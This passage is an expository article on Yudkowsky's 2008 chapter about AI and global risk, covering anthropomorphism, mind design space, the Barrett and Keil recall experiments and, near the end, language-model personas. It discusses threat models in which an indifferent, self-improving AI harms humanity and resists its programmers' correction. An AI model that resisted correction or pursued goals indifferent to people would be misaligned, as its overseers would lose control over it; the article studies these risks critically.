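# Anthropomorphism and indifference in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk

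## The 2008 chapter and the outline of its argument

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is a book chapter by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that people wrongly expect an artificial intelligence to share human motives, and that an AI which neither hated nor loved humanity could still destroy it. The chapter is on pages 308 to 345 of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic edited for Oxford University Press.

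The editors conceived the book in 2004, while Cirkovic was visiting Oxford, and it came out on 3 July 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, recommended it to students, academics, policy-makers and general readers. Baum (2009), who reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives the editors' threshold for a global catastrophe as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. He counts 25 authors and 22 chapters, thirteen of which cover one risk each. The book places AI among the "risks from unintended consequences", between pandemics and particle accelerators. In their introduction, Bostrom and Cirkovic grant that AI is not an imminent risk and is a more controversial worry than disease, but say it is arguably the main challenge humanity faces in the long run. Baum was glad that the book included a chapter on AI, since there was little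 institutional research on the subject.

Yudkowsky was a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for what might happen once machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter.

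Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the book, one on AI and one on the psychology of human error. On 4 June 2006 he sent links to both drafts to several mailing lists, under the subject line "Two draft papers", and asked readers to report any gross mistakes while he could still submit changes. The AI chapter was then titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk", and he described it as the new standard introduction to his subject, replacing an older text of his own. The economist Robin Hanson replied six days later that he thought the chapter on human error excellent but was less satisfied with the one on AI (Hanson, 2006). In the next dated version, the draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments, including Hanson, both editors and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose plan for safe AI Yudkowsky criticizes in the chapter. He kept revising after that, since the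 printed text gives 2007 as the time of writing.

### The opening claims

Yudkowsky begins with the claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". AI researchers had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them, and most observers concluded that AI is hard. Yudkowsky agrees that it is hard, but he thinks this is the wrong lesson. Building a star from hydrogen is hard too, but astronomers have no such reputation because they never promised to build one. He thinks the question is why people so easily believe that they know more about AI than they do.

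In the August draft he connects this with catastrophe through the picture of a button. Few people would press a button that they knew would cause a global disaster, but someone who is confident that the button does something else might well press it. (The passage is missing from the printed introduction, though the button turns up again later in the chapter.)

AI is also the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. Analysts can consult statistics on asteroid strikes, and physicists can use well-confirmed models to estimate the maximum danger from their experiments. Nobody has either for AI, and Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to worry more. Many errors of judgement get worse when information is sparse, so he advises readers to read his other chapter first.

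In the draft's introduction, Yudkowsky also writes that he has not neglected the major works on his topic. As far as he can tell, as of January 2006, "there are no existing major works to cite". That sentence is not in the book. Near the end of the printed chapter he writes instead that AI researchers in 2007 still do not see the problem as part of their field, and that he cannot cite an absence of literature. His search had found mainly brief, non-technical papers, with no major reference in common except Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He also discusses the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its topics included language, creativity and self-improvement, but the proposers did not mention safety even to dismiss it.

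Two footnotes in the book qualify the charge. One credits the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook with a section on ethics and risks. The other concerns a 2006 journal issue on machine ethics, which appeared after Yudkowsky had written the chapter and dealt mostly with near-term systems for narrow tasks.

### Targets, Friendly AI and two kinds of training

Because the word "motive" suggests a human being, Yudkowsky instead uses the term "optimization process", which he defines as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces to produce coherent effects in the world. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up. The target of an optimization process is the region of possible futures into which it steers, here the futures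 in which he arrives at the airport. The definition does not require a mind, so it includes natural selection, which produces intricate working organs without thought.

Yudkowsky uses "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI built with specified benevolent motives and the knowledge needed to build one. The capital F distinguishes the term from "friendly" in the everyday sense.

His account of how such a project might fail depends on two standard ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, programmers give a system examples with the right answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "no cat". The system is often a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. An algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and the programmers then test the network on photographs it wasn't trained on. Even a network with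 a perfect score on the training examples can get new ones wrong, because more than one rule can fit the same data.

A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards rather than by copying right answers. When an action brings a reward (in practice a number), the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely in future. The programmers decide what earns the reward but do not spell out how to earn it. Hibbard's 2001 plan combined the two methods. Machines would first learn to recognize human happiness, and that learned recognition would then supply the reward for more intelligent machines.

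### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky sorts failed attempts at Friendly AI into technical and philosophical failures, categories he calls informal and fuzzy. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but does not do what its builders think it does. His example is a story about a neural network that was supposed to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody.

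Bostrom and Cirkovic describe philosophical failure as getting what one wished for and finding it misguided or worthless, and technical failure as not getting what one wished for. A project can suffer from both at once, and Yudkowsky thinks the two are not sharply distinct. He says that although people should in theory decide what they want before working out how to get it, in practice it often takes deep technical understanding to work out what one wants.

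Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is the communists of the late nineteenth century. Many of them, he writes, were honest, intelligent and well-intentioned. They expected a revolution to free labourers from long hours of backbreaking work for little money, and they had no example of Soviet Russia to learn from. He stresses their good character because, he argues, anyone who blames every tragedy on evil or unusual stupidity will look inward, correctly find neither, and conclude that it could never happen to them.

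A programmer might build an AI to implement communism, libertarianism or another favoured system, sincerely believing that utopia will follow. One could call this arrogance, but Yudkowsky adds a diagnosis from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and describes the folly as "programming means instead of ends". The programmer's decision combines an empirical belief (under this system people will be happier, work fewer hours and own more) with a value judgement (such a life is better than the present one). A person who discovers that the belief is false can drop the system and keep the value, but an AI given only the decision cannot.

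An AI need not inherit its makers' factual mistakes. Yudkowsky imagines that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century computing pioneer, had lived before Copernicus, and that programmers of that age had built a general AI while believing that the Sun went round the Earth. If they had given it sound rules for learning from evidence, it could have discovered their error, even if they knew no Newtonian mechanics. He has in mind the rules of Bayesian probability theory, which prescribes how far new evidence should shift a belief.

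Yudkowsky makes a similar point with chess. A programmer who wants a machine to play better than she does cannot write in the moves, because then it would play no better than she does. She has to write a search for winning moves instead. She can then no longer predict the machine's exact moves, though she still knows what problem she has set it.

The example is a slightly odd illustration of aiming at the wrong thing, because the programmer's goals are decent and the trouble comes from a mistaken factual belief, fixed in a way that no evidence can correct. Yudkowsky seems to have noticed this. In the August 2006 draft, he ended the example with a remark, left out of the book, that such a confusion would probably not tempt a programmer who knew decision theory, and that he would call it a philosophical failure but blame it on a lack of technical knowledge.

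### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky spreads his case over several sections and never numbers its steps. In numbered form it comes to this:

1. People predict other minds by consulting their own. Humans evolved among other humans, and imagining oneself in another person's place is a good way to guess what that person will do. People do the same with an AI, often without noticing. The result is anthropomorphism, the expectation of human properties (here above all human motives) in something that is not human.

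2. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do. Yudkowsky calls the set of all possible minds "mind design space" and puts humanity in a tiny circle in one corner of it. The term "AI" covers a vast range of the rest, so the question of what "AIs" will want has no general answer.

3. Ability does not settle motive. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky names this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Optimists commit it when they infer that an AI will cure diseases because it could, and pessimists commit it when they infer in the same way that an AI will wipe out humanity.

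4. A sufficiently powerful system with a target that leaves humans out would harm them. Such a system is indifferent, in the sense that human welfare counts neither for nor against any outcome. It would rearrange matter to suit its target, and people and everything they live on consist of matter.

5. Builders can install such a target by mistake, through technical failure, philosophical failure or both.

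Yudkowsky concludes that well-meaning people could cause a catastrophe because they wrongly believe their AI will be friendly. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as the builders recognize their ignorance.

Yudkowsky compares building beneficial AI to civil engineering. Engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle, and they do not have to. They choose one design that they understand well enough to say that it will. Builders of AI would likewise have to choose one optimization process and have good grounds for saying that its effects will be beneficial. He does not conclude that AI in general will turn on humanity, since that would be another forecast about all possible minds.

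The word "powerful" in the fourth premise depends on a separate argument about speed. Yudkowsky expects that an AI able to improve its own code might gain intelligence very suddenly, and he compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The physicists added material slowly and steadily. If each fission had triggered 0.9994 further fissions on average, the reaction would have died away; at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. He thinks a small difference in how many further improvements each self-improvement makes possible could matter in the same way. Bostrom and Cirkovic caution that this claim is about how steep the rise would be, not when it would begin, so someone could accept it and still expect the rise to be a long way off. Yudkowsky does not count on advance warning. He holds that programmers must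 solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone builds a general AI, because they probably could not correct an AI that had become smarter than they were and resisted the change.

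## Why people expect other minds to be like their own

Yudkowsky's first premise is that people predict other minds by consulting their own. For this to be true, human minds must be similar enough for the habit to work among humans, and people must also apply it to nonhuman things. He supports the first claim with an argument from genetics and the second mainly with a 1996 experiment about God and an imaginary computer.

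### The ten-gene calculation

Suppose a trait works only if an animal has all ten of the genes it requires. If half the animals in the species carry each gene, independently of the others, the chance that a given animal has all ten is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky works through only this case. More generally, if a share *p* of the animals carries each of *n* genes independently, the share with all of them is *p* to the power *n*.

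| Share of animals carrying each gene | Animals with all 10 genes | Animals with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a trait requires ten genes, about two in three animals lack it even when nine in ten carry each gene. With a thousand genes, each carried by 99% of animals, only about 1 animal in 23,000 would have them all.

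The same arithmetic applies to how such a trait could spread. The tenth gene helps an animal only if the other nine are already there. When half the animals carry each of those nine, only 1 animal in 512 has them all, so selection in favour of the tenth is very weak. When 99% carry each one, 91% of animals have all nine, and the tenth gene almost always helps. Yudkowsky compares this with fur, which is a significant advantage only where cold is a reliable part of the environment. For a gene that depends on another gene, the rest of the gene pool is part of the environment too. Complex traits therefore have to evolve one part at a time, with each new part spreading once the parts it needs are nearly universal. In Yudkowsky's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both will have wings.

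Yudkowsky takes the reasoning from Tooby and Cosmides (1990), two founders of evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, they compare organisms to a car engine. Painting the radiator hose another colour changes nothing, but a significant change to the design of almost any working part will stop the engine unless the engineer changes other parts to match. Organisms also need matching parts, and sexual reproduction makes the matching hard because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes.

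Males and females both carry nearly all the genes for both sexes' organs, and a switch determines which set becomes active. The switch is a gene on the Y chromosome in humans and the temperature at which the eggs incubate in alligators. Tooby and Cosmides argue that if only females carried the genes for female organs and only males carried the genes for male ones, children would inherit a jumble of both sets and have neither working system.

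No two stomachs have exactly the same size or shape, but all have the same basic design. Tooby and Cosmides expect brains to vary in the same limited way. Yudkowsky, following them, calls this the psychic unity of humankind. He adds that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

Every person is genetically unique, but Tooby and Cosmides think that most of this variation is a defence against parasites. They compare it to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The occupants would find the houses identical, but termites that had eaten through the wooden one could do nothing with the other two. In people, the materials that vary are proteins. Children whose proteins differ from their parents' are harder for the parents' germs to live in, though their organs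 work the same way.

### Objections to a shared human psychology

The calculation assumes that genes are inherited independently, but genes that are close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides accept this for small groups of genes, but say that nobody has observed a hundred cooperating genes fused into one unit in humans. In the ruff, a wading bird, a flipped stretch of chromosome with about a hundred genes is inherited as a block, and males that inherit it differ from other males in both plumage and courtship. So evolution can maintain two complex designs in one species, although the ruff is an unusual case and provides little evidence about people.

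Genetic switches leave more room for people to differ. In principle, everyone could carry the genes for two complete personalities, with a single gene determining which one develops. Natural selection could keep both personalities in the population if each did better when it was rare, as with "hawks" that escalate fights and "doves" that back down. Tooby and Cosmides cannot rule this out, but they expect it to be uncommon because an animal that can adapt its behaviour to its surroundings will usually do better than one whose genes fix its behaviour at conception.

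A more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's purpose is that people can share a mechanism without sharing a motive, as Tooby and Cosmides themselves say. They suppose that everyone has machinery for sexual jealousy, in a male or a female version, but that someone will never feel jealous if nothing triggers it. They also suppose that all humans have a mechanism that regulates aggression, but that inherited differences make some people quicker to anger. The genetic argument also applies only to complex machinery that natural selection built. Someone who thinks the mind is mostly a general-purpose learner could accept the whole argument and conclude that people share a way of learning but get most of their wants from culture. Tooby and Cosmides reject that picture because they think a mind with no specialized machinery could not have solved the problems our ancestors faced.

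The philosopher of science David Buller goes further and rejects claims of a universal human nature, as Scientific American's *Psyching Out Evolutionary Psychology* reports. Buller agrees that natural selection shaped the mind, but he objects to treating a species like a chemical element, as a natural kind whose members all share a defining nature.

Yudkowsky slightly overstates his case when he says that evolutionary biology *requires* people everywhere to have the same emotions. It requires only that complex inherited machinery be nearly universal within each sex. That is enough for his argument, which needs people to be far more like one another than an AI has to be like them. The constant reshuffling of genes keeps human minds alike, and software has no equivalent process. An AI might still resemble people for some other reason, such as having learned from their writing.

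### Prediction from the inside

If human minds share most of their machinery, you can predict what someone else will do by imagining yourself in their position. Suppose a colleague is about to discover that someone has taken credit for her work. You imagine this happening to you, notice that you would be angry, and expect her to be angry too. You don't need a theory of how anger works, because your own mind produces it in much the same way as hers. If you know that she differs from you, perhaps because she is more patient or has just resigned and no longer cares, you adjust the prediction.

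Yudkowsky thinks that humans evolved to expect other minds to be like their own. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so they didn't need to check first whether it was built like one. People also don't notice how much they take for granted when they make this assumption. Yudkowsky remarks that no anthropologist comes back from a newly discovered tribe to report excitedly that its members eat food and tell each other stories.

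Philosophers of mind dispute how much everyday prediction works like this and how much relies on rules of thumb, such as the rule that insulted people get angry. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the dispute, and it makes little difference to his argument, because rules learned by watching people would also go wrong when applied to something that isn't human.

Yudkowsky gives an example from *The Matrix* (1999). Agent Smith, supposedly an artificial intelligence, is at first cool and expressionless. Later, while interrogating a human prisoner, he confesses his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the ordinary human expression of disgust. The film-makers made him seem unfeeling at first but still gave him human emotions.

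### The monster and the torn dress

Covers of old pulp science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off an attractive woman in a torn dress, though an alien with a wholly separate evolutionary history would have no obvious reason to want her. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist reasoned that all minds are wired alike and that the alien must therefore find women attractive. He thinks the artist probably gave no thought to the alien's mind and treated the woman's sexiness as a property she had, like her height, regardless of who was looking.

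The physicist and probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of mistake the mind projection fallacy, which means taking a fact about one's own state of mind for a property of the thing observed. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the phrase "mysterious phenomenon". If someone doesn't understand a phenomenon, that is a fact about the person, not the phenomenon. Attractiveness similarly depends on both the woman and the observer's tastes. The artist treats it as a property of the woman alone, and so assumes that even an insect would find her attractive.

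This differs somewhat from putting yourself in another's place. With the colleague, you know you are predicting a mind and could stop to ask whether it resembles yours. Yudkowsky uses the example of the artist to argue that people can also anthropomorphize without realizing they are predicting a mind, and so without asking that question.

The magazine covers illustrate the mistake, but they are weak evidence that the artists made it. The publishers were selling to humans, so an artist who knew that giant insects would prefer other giant insects still had good commercial reason to paint the woman.

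Yudkowsky then imagines someone objecting to the artist that a male giant bug would more likely desire female giant bugs. The artist replies that the aliens may start out liking hard shells, but when they meet humans they will realize that human skin is much nicer and softer, and if they are advanced enough they will re-engineer themselves to like it.

Yudkowsky calls the artist's new argument a fallacy at one remove. The reasons seem to be about the aliens, but the artist has only moved the human preference from the conclusion into one of the steps. An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to consider softness an improvement or to want its taste changed. The artist has shown at most that the aliens *could* alter themselves. Inferring that they would is the mistake Yudkowsky mocks with his example of giant cheesecakes. He adds that a longer argument is no safer, since each further step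 is another place where someone can make a human assumption without noticing.

He also says that if the mental picture came first and the reasons afterwards, then anthropomorphism is the real cause of the belief, whatever the reasons are. This is a fair account of where the belief came from, but it can't settle whether the belief is true. People sometimes find good arguments for things they already believed, and a human-looking conclusion might follow from premises that assume nothing human. Yudkowsky's own forecast that a powerful AI would take resources from people, for example, looks rather human. A fairer test is to ask whether each step of the argument would still hold for a creature with quite different wants, and the artist's argument fails this test at the word "nicer".

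### What biologists expected of natural selection

Yudkowsky thinks professional scientists made the same mistake about a real process, evolution. Later in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he writes that many biologists before the 1960s expected evolution to do all sorts of kind things, and worked out elaborate reasons why it would. They put themselves in evolution's place, asked what would be good for the species, and looked for ways selection might produce it.

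In a well-known case, the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not eat all its food, which is what a sensible manager of the population would have them do. He reasoned that restraint would spread because groups that showed it would survive while reckless breeders starved.

Within a restrained group, unrestrained animals leave more young. Suppose that restrained parents leave two surviving young each, unrestrained parents leave three, and the young take after their parents. If 1% of the group is unrestrained at the start, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained animals grows by half every generation, from 1 to 99 to more than 1 to 1 by the twelfth. The group may well be heading for famine, but a future famine doesn't help the restrained animals leave more young now. Restraint could win only if whole groups died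 out and were replaced fast enough to outweigh a loss that occurs in every generation, and groups usually last much longer than the animals in them.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George C. Williams argued that biologists should not call something an adaptation for the good of a group if selection among individuals can explain it. In his example, a herd of deer may be fast because each deer is good at saving itself, not because the herd was designed to be fast. W. D. Hamilton had contributed to this correction in 1964 by showing how a gene for helping can spread when those who get the help are relatives likely to carry the same gene. Biologists have since revived the idea of selection between groups for special conditions, but few would now assume that a trait exists because it benefits the species.

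Tooby and Cosmides build on both men's work when they define an adaptation by its effect on the reproduction of an individual or the individual's relatives. They warn psychologists that this standard is very different from happiness, social harmony, health or long life, though it often coincides with them.

Yudkowsky explains that the biologists started from an outcome they would have liked and reasoned back to a way of producing it. Their predictions kept differing from what happened in nature because natural selection does not work backwards from an outcome. He recommends evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, to anyone who wants to practise not anthropomorphizing, because it provides worked examples in which the sympathetic guess was wrong.

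It is well established that the biologists were wrong, but Yudkowsky's explanation, that they imagined themselves in evolution's place, is harder to check. Many animals do lay fewer eggs than they could, and someone who saw this might have concluded from it alone that animals hold back for the good of the group. Still, the arithmetic above is not difficult, and the fact that so few people did it while the conclusion was agreeable gives his explanation some support.

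### God, Uncomp and the recall test

Yudkowsky takes his experimental evidence from *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) studied whether people think about God in the way they say they do. People who are asked directly tend to give the theology they have learned, so Barrett and Keil gave people stories and looked at what they remembered wrongly.

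For the first set of tests they recruited 52 students aged 17 to 28, including followers of various religions and many atheists and agnostics. The students heard eight recorded stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy gets his leg caught between rocks in a fast river and starts to pray. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long pushes one of the rocks so that the boy can get free.

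After each story the students answered a few filler questions, so that they would not just repeat the wording from memory. Then they heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to mark whether the information in each had been in the story. Of the 66 statements in all, 44 tested plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 added a human limitation that was not in the story, so the right answer was always no. One example was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. A God who can do many things at once would not need to finish one prayer before answering another.

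Students got 86.2% of the plain facts right but only 38.8% of the statements about God. Yet in a questionnaire, 17 of 18 said that God can read minds, knows everything and can perform several mental activities at once. None said that God is in one place at a time.

Barrett and Keil gave another 15 students the same stories with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. The experimenter read out a description of Uncomp twice. In the description, the United Nations has built Uncomp by 4093 to keep the peace and do good. It consists of pairs of tiny disks, with a sensor and an effector in each pair, that cover every square centimetre of the Earth. It has no central processor, never moves, can read minds, and performs many functions in many places at once. The students then took a seven-question quiz, and 14 of the 15 made no mistakes.

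The students still got only 49.1% of the Uncomp statements right, against 81.5% of the plain facts. Some remembered Uncomp as moving, minutes after correctly answering that it could not. To allow for ordinary forgetfulness, Barrett and Keil also divided each student's score on these statements by that student's score on the plain facts. This adjusted accuracy was 59.9% for Uncomp and 45.1% for God, a statistically significant difference. Yudkowsky correctly reports that people anthropomorphized the computer strongly, but less than they did God.

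The Uncomp score is harder to interpret than the God score. A student who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. The God score was significantly below half, so the students were leaning towards the human version. The Uncomp score was almost exactly half. The same students did well on the plain facts, so they were probably not guessing at everything, but they may just have been confused about a strange machine they had learned about a few minutes earlier. Barrett and Keil themselves suggest that the concept may have been too new and complicated to apply.

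Yudkowsky does not mention that Barrett and Keil also ran a version without any burden on memory. Another 81 students read the stories on paper, kept them in view, and took as long as they liked. Barrett and Keil varied the main character and what the students knew about that character.

| Main character and preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, with an instruction to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
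| God, with no special instruction | 62.2% |
| God, after students rated statements about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings, with written descriptions of their powers to hand | 92.5% |

The invented beings, Mog, Beebo and Swek, came from another dimension and had powers much like those people ascribe to God. Students almost stopped making the mistake when they had the descriptions in front of them. In a final study, 13 students rewrote four of the stories in their own words, without a list of statements that might mislead them. Half of the 52 retellings added a human limitation. A typical addition to a story about birds singing near an airport was that a jet was too loud for God to hear the birds.

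### Whether the stories produce the effect

Barrett repeated the recall test with Hindu participants in 1998 and got much the same result, so the finding isn't limited to American students. But he used the same kind of story, so the repetition can't show whether the stories themselves caused the result.

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argues that the stories themselves suggest a human-like God. In the one about the boy in the river, *though* God was answering a prayer elsewhere, God responded *before long*. "Though" implies that the response is surprising given the other prayer, and it is surprising only if God has to be in one place or finish one job before starting another. A competent reader picks up this hint, so on this account the students were working out what the author meant rather than falling back on a private, human-like God. One of them almost said as much,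 writing in the retelling study that the story *suggests* God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time, and comparing God with Santa Claus.

Westh also disputes an explanation that had become popular with scholars of religion, that people use a simple, human-like idea of God when thinking quickly and an abstract one when they have time to reflect. If that were right, students should have made fewer mistakes when they had the text in front of them and no time limit, but the number of mistakes didn't fall much when the character was God.

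Barrett and Keil had anticipated part of this. They reasoned that if the wording forced the mistakes, it should have forced them for Mog, Beebo and Swek as well. Westh replies that readers weigh all the cues they have, and that the students in that condition had a written description beside them that pointed to a non-human character. He considers such a description a stronger cue than the questions about God that the comparison group answered. He proposes removing the loaded words from the stories and running the experiment again. He expects the effect to shrink but not vanish, since he thinks narrative itself invites human-like characters. He notes that in Babylonian and Assyrian religion, the god Girra was literally fire in rituals but entirely human-like in stories.

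Westh's reading fits the numbers at least as well as the original one, and it weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than one might expect. People who are not engineers have mostly met powerful AI in novels and films, and if those stories lead them to imagine a human-like agent, they will still get the wrong picture. Their mistake would then come partly from the medium, not only from instinct.

### Motives and the case of AI

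A bigger problem for the chapter is that none of the test's 22 statements concerned what Uncomp wants. They concerned whether God or Uncomp moves about, has a location, needs senses to find things out, can be drowned out by noise, or does one thing at a time. Westh points out that several of these are limits on any physical object or living thing, not on minds in particular.

The experiment could not easily have detected a mistake about motives either. Students read that Uncomp had a program for ethics and another for emotions, and that its builders meant it to do good. A student who assumed that Uncomp cared about the boy in the river would have been following that description. Yudkowsky worries about people who assume an AI has such motives when nobody has built them in, and Barrett and Keil did not test that.

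Later work on religion, *Attributes of God* (2016), comes a little closer. It asked people in three studies whether various human properties could apply to God. In the first, participants accepted significantly more psychological properties than physiological ones. That would fit Yudkowsky's argument, since people imagine an AI as roughly a mind without a body. But religions teach that God loves and forgives, so believers may only have been repeating what they had learned, and no such teaching exists about computers.

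Barrett and Keil support the narrower claim that people can hold a correct belief about a non-human agent, pass a quiz on it, and then reason as if it were false. An engineer's sincere statement that an AI is nothing like a person is therefore poor evidence that the engineer isn't treating it as one.

Yudkowsky calls the bias insidious because it operates without intention or awareness, and even when people know better. The results suggest that it is easier to resist than this implies, given the right kind of help. Telling students that God was radically different from a human had no significant effect, but nearly all the errors disappeared when students were given a specific account of what Mog, Beebo and Swek could do and were allowed to consult it while answering.

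## The range of possible minds, and systems trained on human text

The more a nonhuman mind can differ from a human one, the more wrong people can be when they use their own minds to predict it. Yudkowsky's second premise is that the difference can be very large, and he presents this as a picture.

### The map of mind design space

Yudkowsky describes a map of mind design space in which a tiny circle contains all human minds. That circle lies inside a larger but still tiny one that contains all biological life, and the rest of the huge map contains every other kind of mind. The whole map lies within the even larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection, a process that optimizes without being a mind.

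The circle for biological life is small partly because evolution preserves old parts. Homeotic genes control the layout of an embryo's body by regulating when many other genes activate. A mutation in one of them can produce a fruit fly embryo that is normal except that it has no head. Natural selection removes such mutations, so many of these genes are still the same in humans and flies. ATP synthase, which supplies cells with energy, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. An AI would inherit none of these parts, and Yudkowsky remarks that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

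The petunia remark compares machinery, but the anthropomorphism that worries Yudkowsky is mostly about motives. Two chess programs can have no code in common and still both search for winning moves, so a wide range of designs doesn't guarantee an equally wide range of goals.

Yudkowsky concludes from the map that this enormous space of possibilities "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". He means that nobody may assume an AI has some human property merely because it is a mind. An AI could still resemble a human, since humans are on the map too.

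### From a large space to an actual machine

Knowing how many minds are possible doesn't help predict which ones people will build. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill a line of a hundred characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Readers still expect a novel to contain sentences, because a writer chose the letters.

Let *q*(*m*) be the probability that a particular group of builders ends up with mind *m*. The chance that they end up with a human-like mind is the sum of *q*(*m*) over all human-like minds. If their way of building favours such minds, the sum can be close to 1 even though human-like minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. It would equal that fraction only if the builders picked a design at random with every design equally likely. Nobody makes software that way, and because there are infinitely many possible programs, they can't all have the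 same chance.

The range of possible minds can't by itself support a forecast, whether hopeful or gloomy. Even if most possible minds care nothing for people, it doesn't follow that the ones engineers build will be indifferent too. But anyone who expects an AI to have a human trait needs to explain how the trait would get there. Humans share traits because of common descent and the constant reshuffling of genes. In 2006 hardly anyone had a comparable explanation for AI, and "outlaws" was then a fair, if slightly grand, description of the position.

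### Multiplication, bridges and alchemy

Yudkowsky does discuss how builders select from the space. He first asks what "Artificial Intelligences" will do, then admits that he deliberately worded the question so that nobody could answer it. He cites the mathematician Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no general method can take an arbitrary program and determine whether what it computes has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

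Yudkowsky's example is multiplication. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program multiplies two numbers. For any program P, someone could write a new program that accepts two numbers, runs P until it finishes, and then multiplies the numbers. The new program multiplies only if P eventually stops, because otherwise it never gives an answer. The checker's result for the new program would therefore show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Essentially the same argument works for the other properties that Rice's theorem covers.

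Rice's theorem rules out every universal method for predicting what programs will do, including anthropomorphism. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand and don't need a method that works on all the others. They can also prove things about one particular program, or be right about most programs of a familiar kind. The chapter uses the theorem to show that "what will AIs do?" is a bad question, and that "what will this design do?" might be a good one.

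Yudkowsky's bridge builders choose the design and need to vouch for only that one structure. They can also leave a safety margin. A bridge that will carry at least 30 tons is good enough, even if nobody knows the exact load that would break it. Yudkowsky adds that showing rigorously that a bridge will hold a minimum load may still take much of the theory needed to calculate its exact limit.

He contrasts them with alchemists, who expected a series of chemicals to turn lead into gold. The alchemists had an obvious reason to want gold, but no reason to think those chemicals would turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead, or lead into water. Yudkowsky thinks some early neural network researchers similarly expected training to make a network "intelligent". He fears that people will build AI from a pile of algorithms that happen to work, without understanding the combination, and will believe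 just as vaguely that it will be friendly.

The makers of today's language models fall somewhere between his two cases. They choose the network's general structure, its training text and the training procedure, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights, and no engineer can predict the system's behaviour by inspecting them. This is alarming by the standard of the bridge. But the system is not a random draw from the map of possible minds, because humans wrote the overwhelming majority of its training text.

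### Assistants as characters

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in text such as news articles, stories and forum discussions. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. In later stages, together called post-training, developers use sample conversations and rewards to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

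In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, argue that this history makes human analogies useful. In one of their examples, a woman called Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. A model that has learned to continue millions of texts can therefore simulate many people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They acknowledge that the idea isn't new. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also describes models as able to adopt different "personas" drawn from their training content.

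Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant character, as one would to David. They also see each training example as evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence could be. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that an honest programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers while a malicious programmer does so in 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after three of them the odds are about 125 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it and the odds would barely have moved. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of this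 view, in which post-training only updates such odds, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

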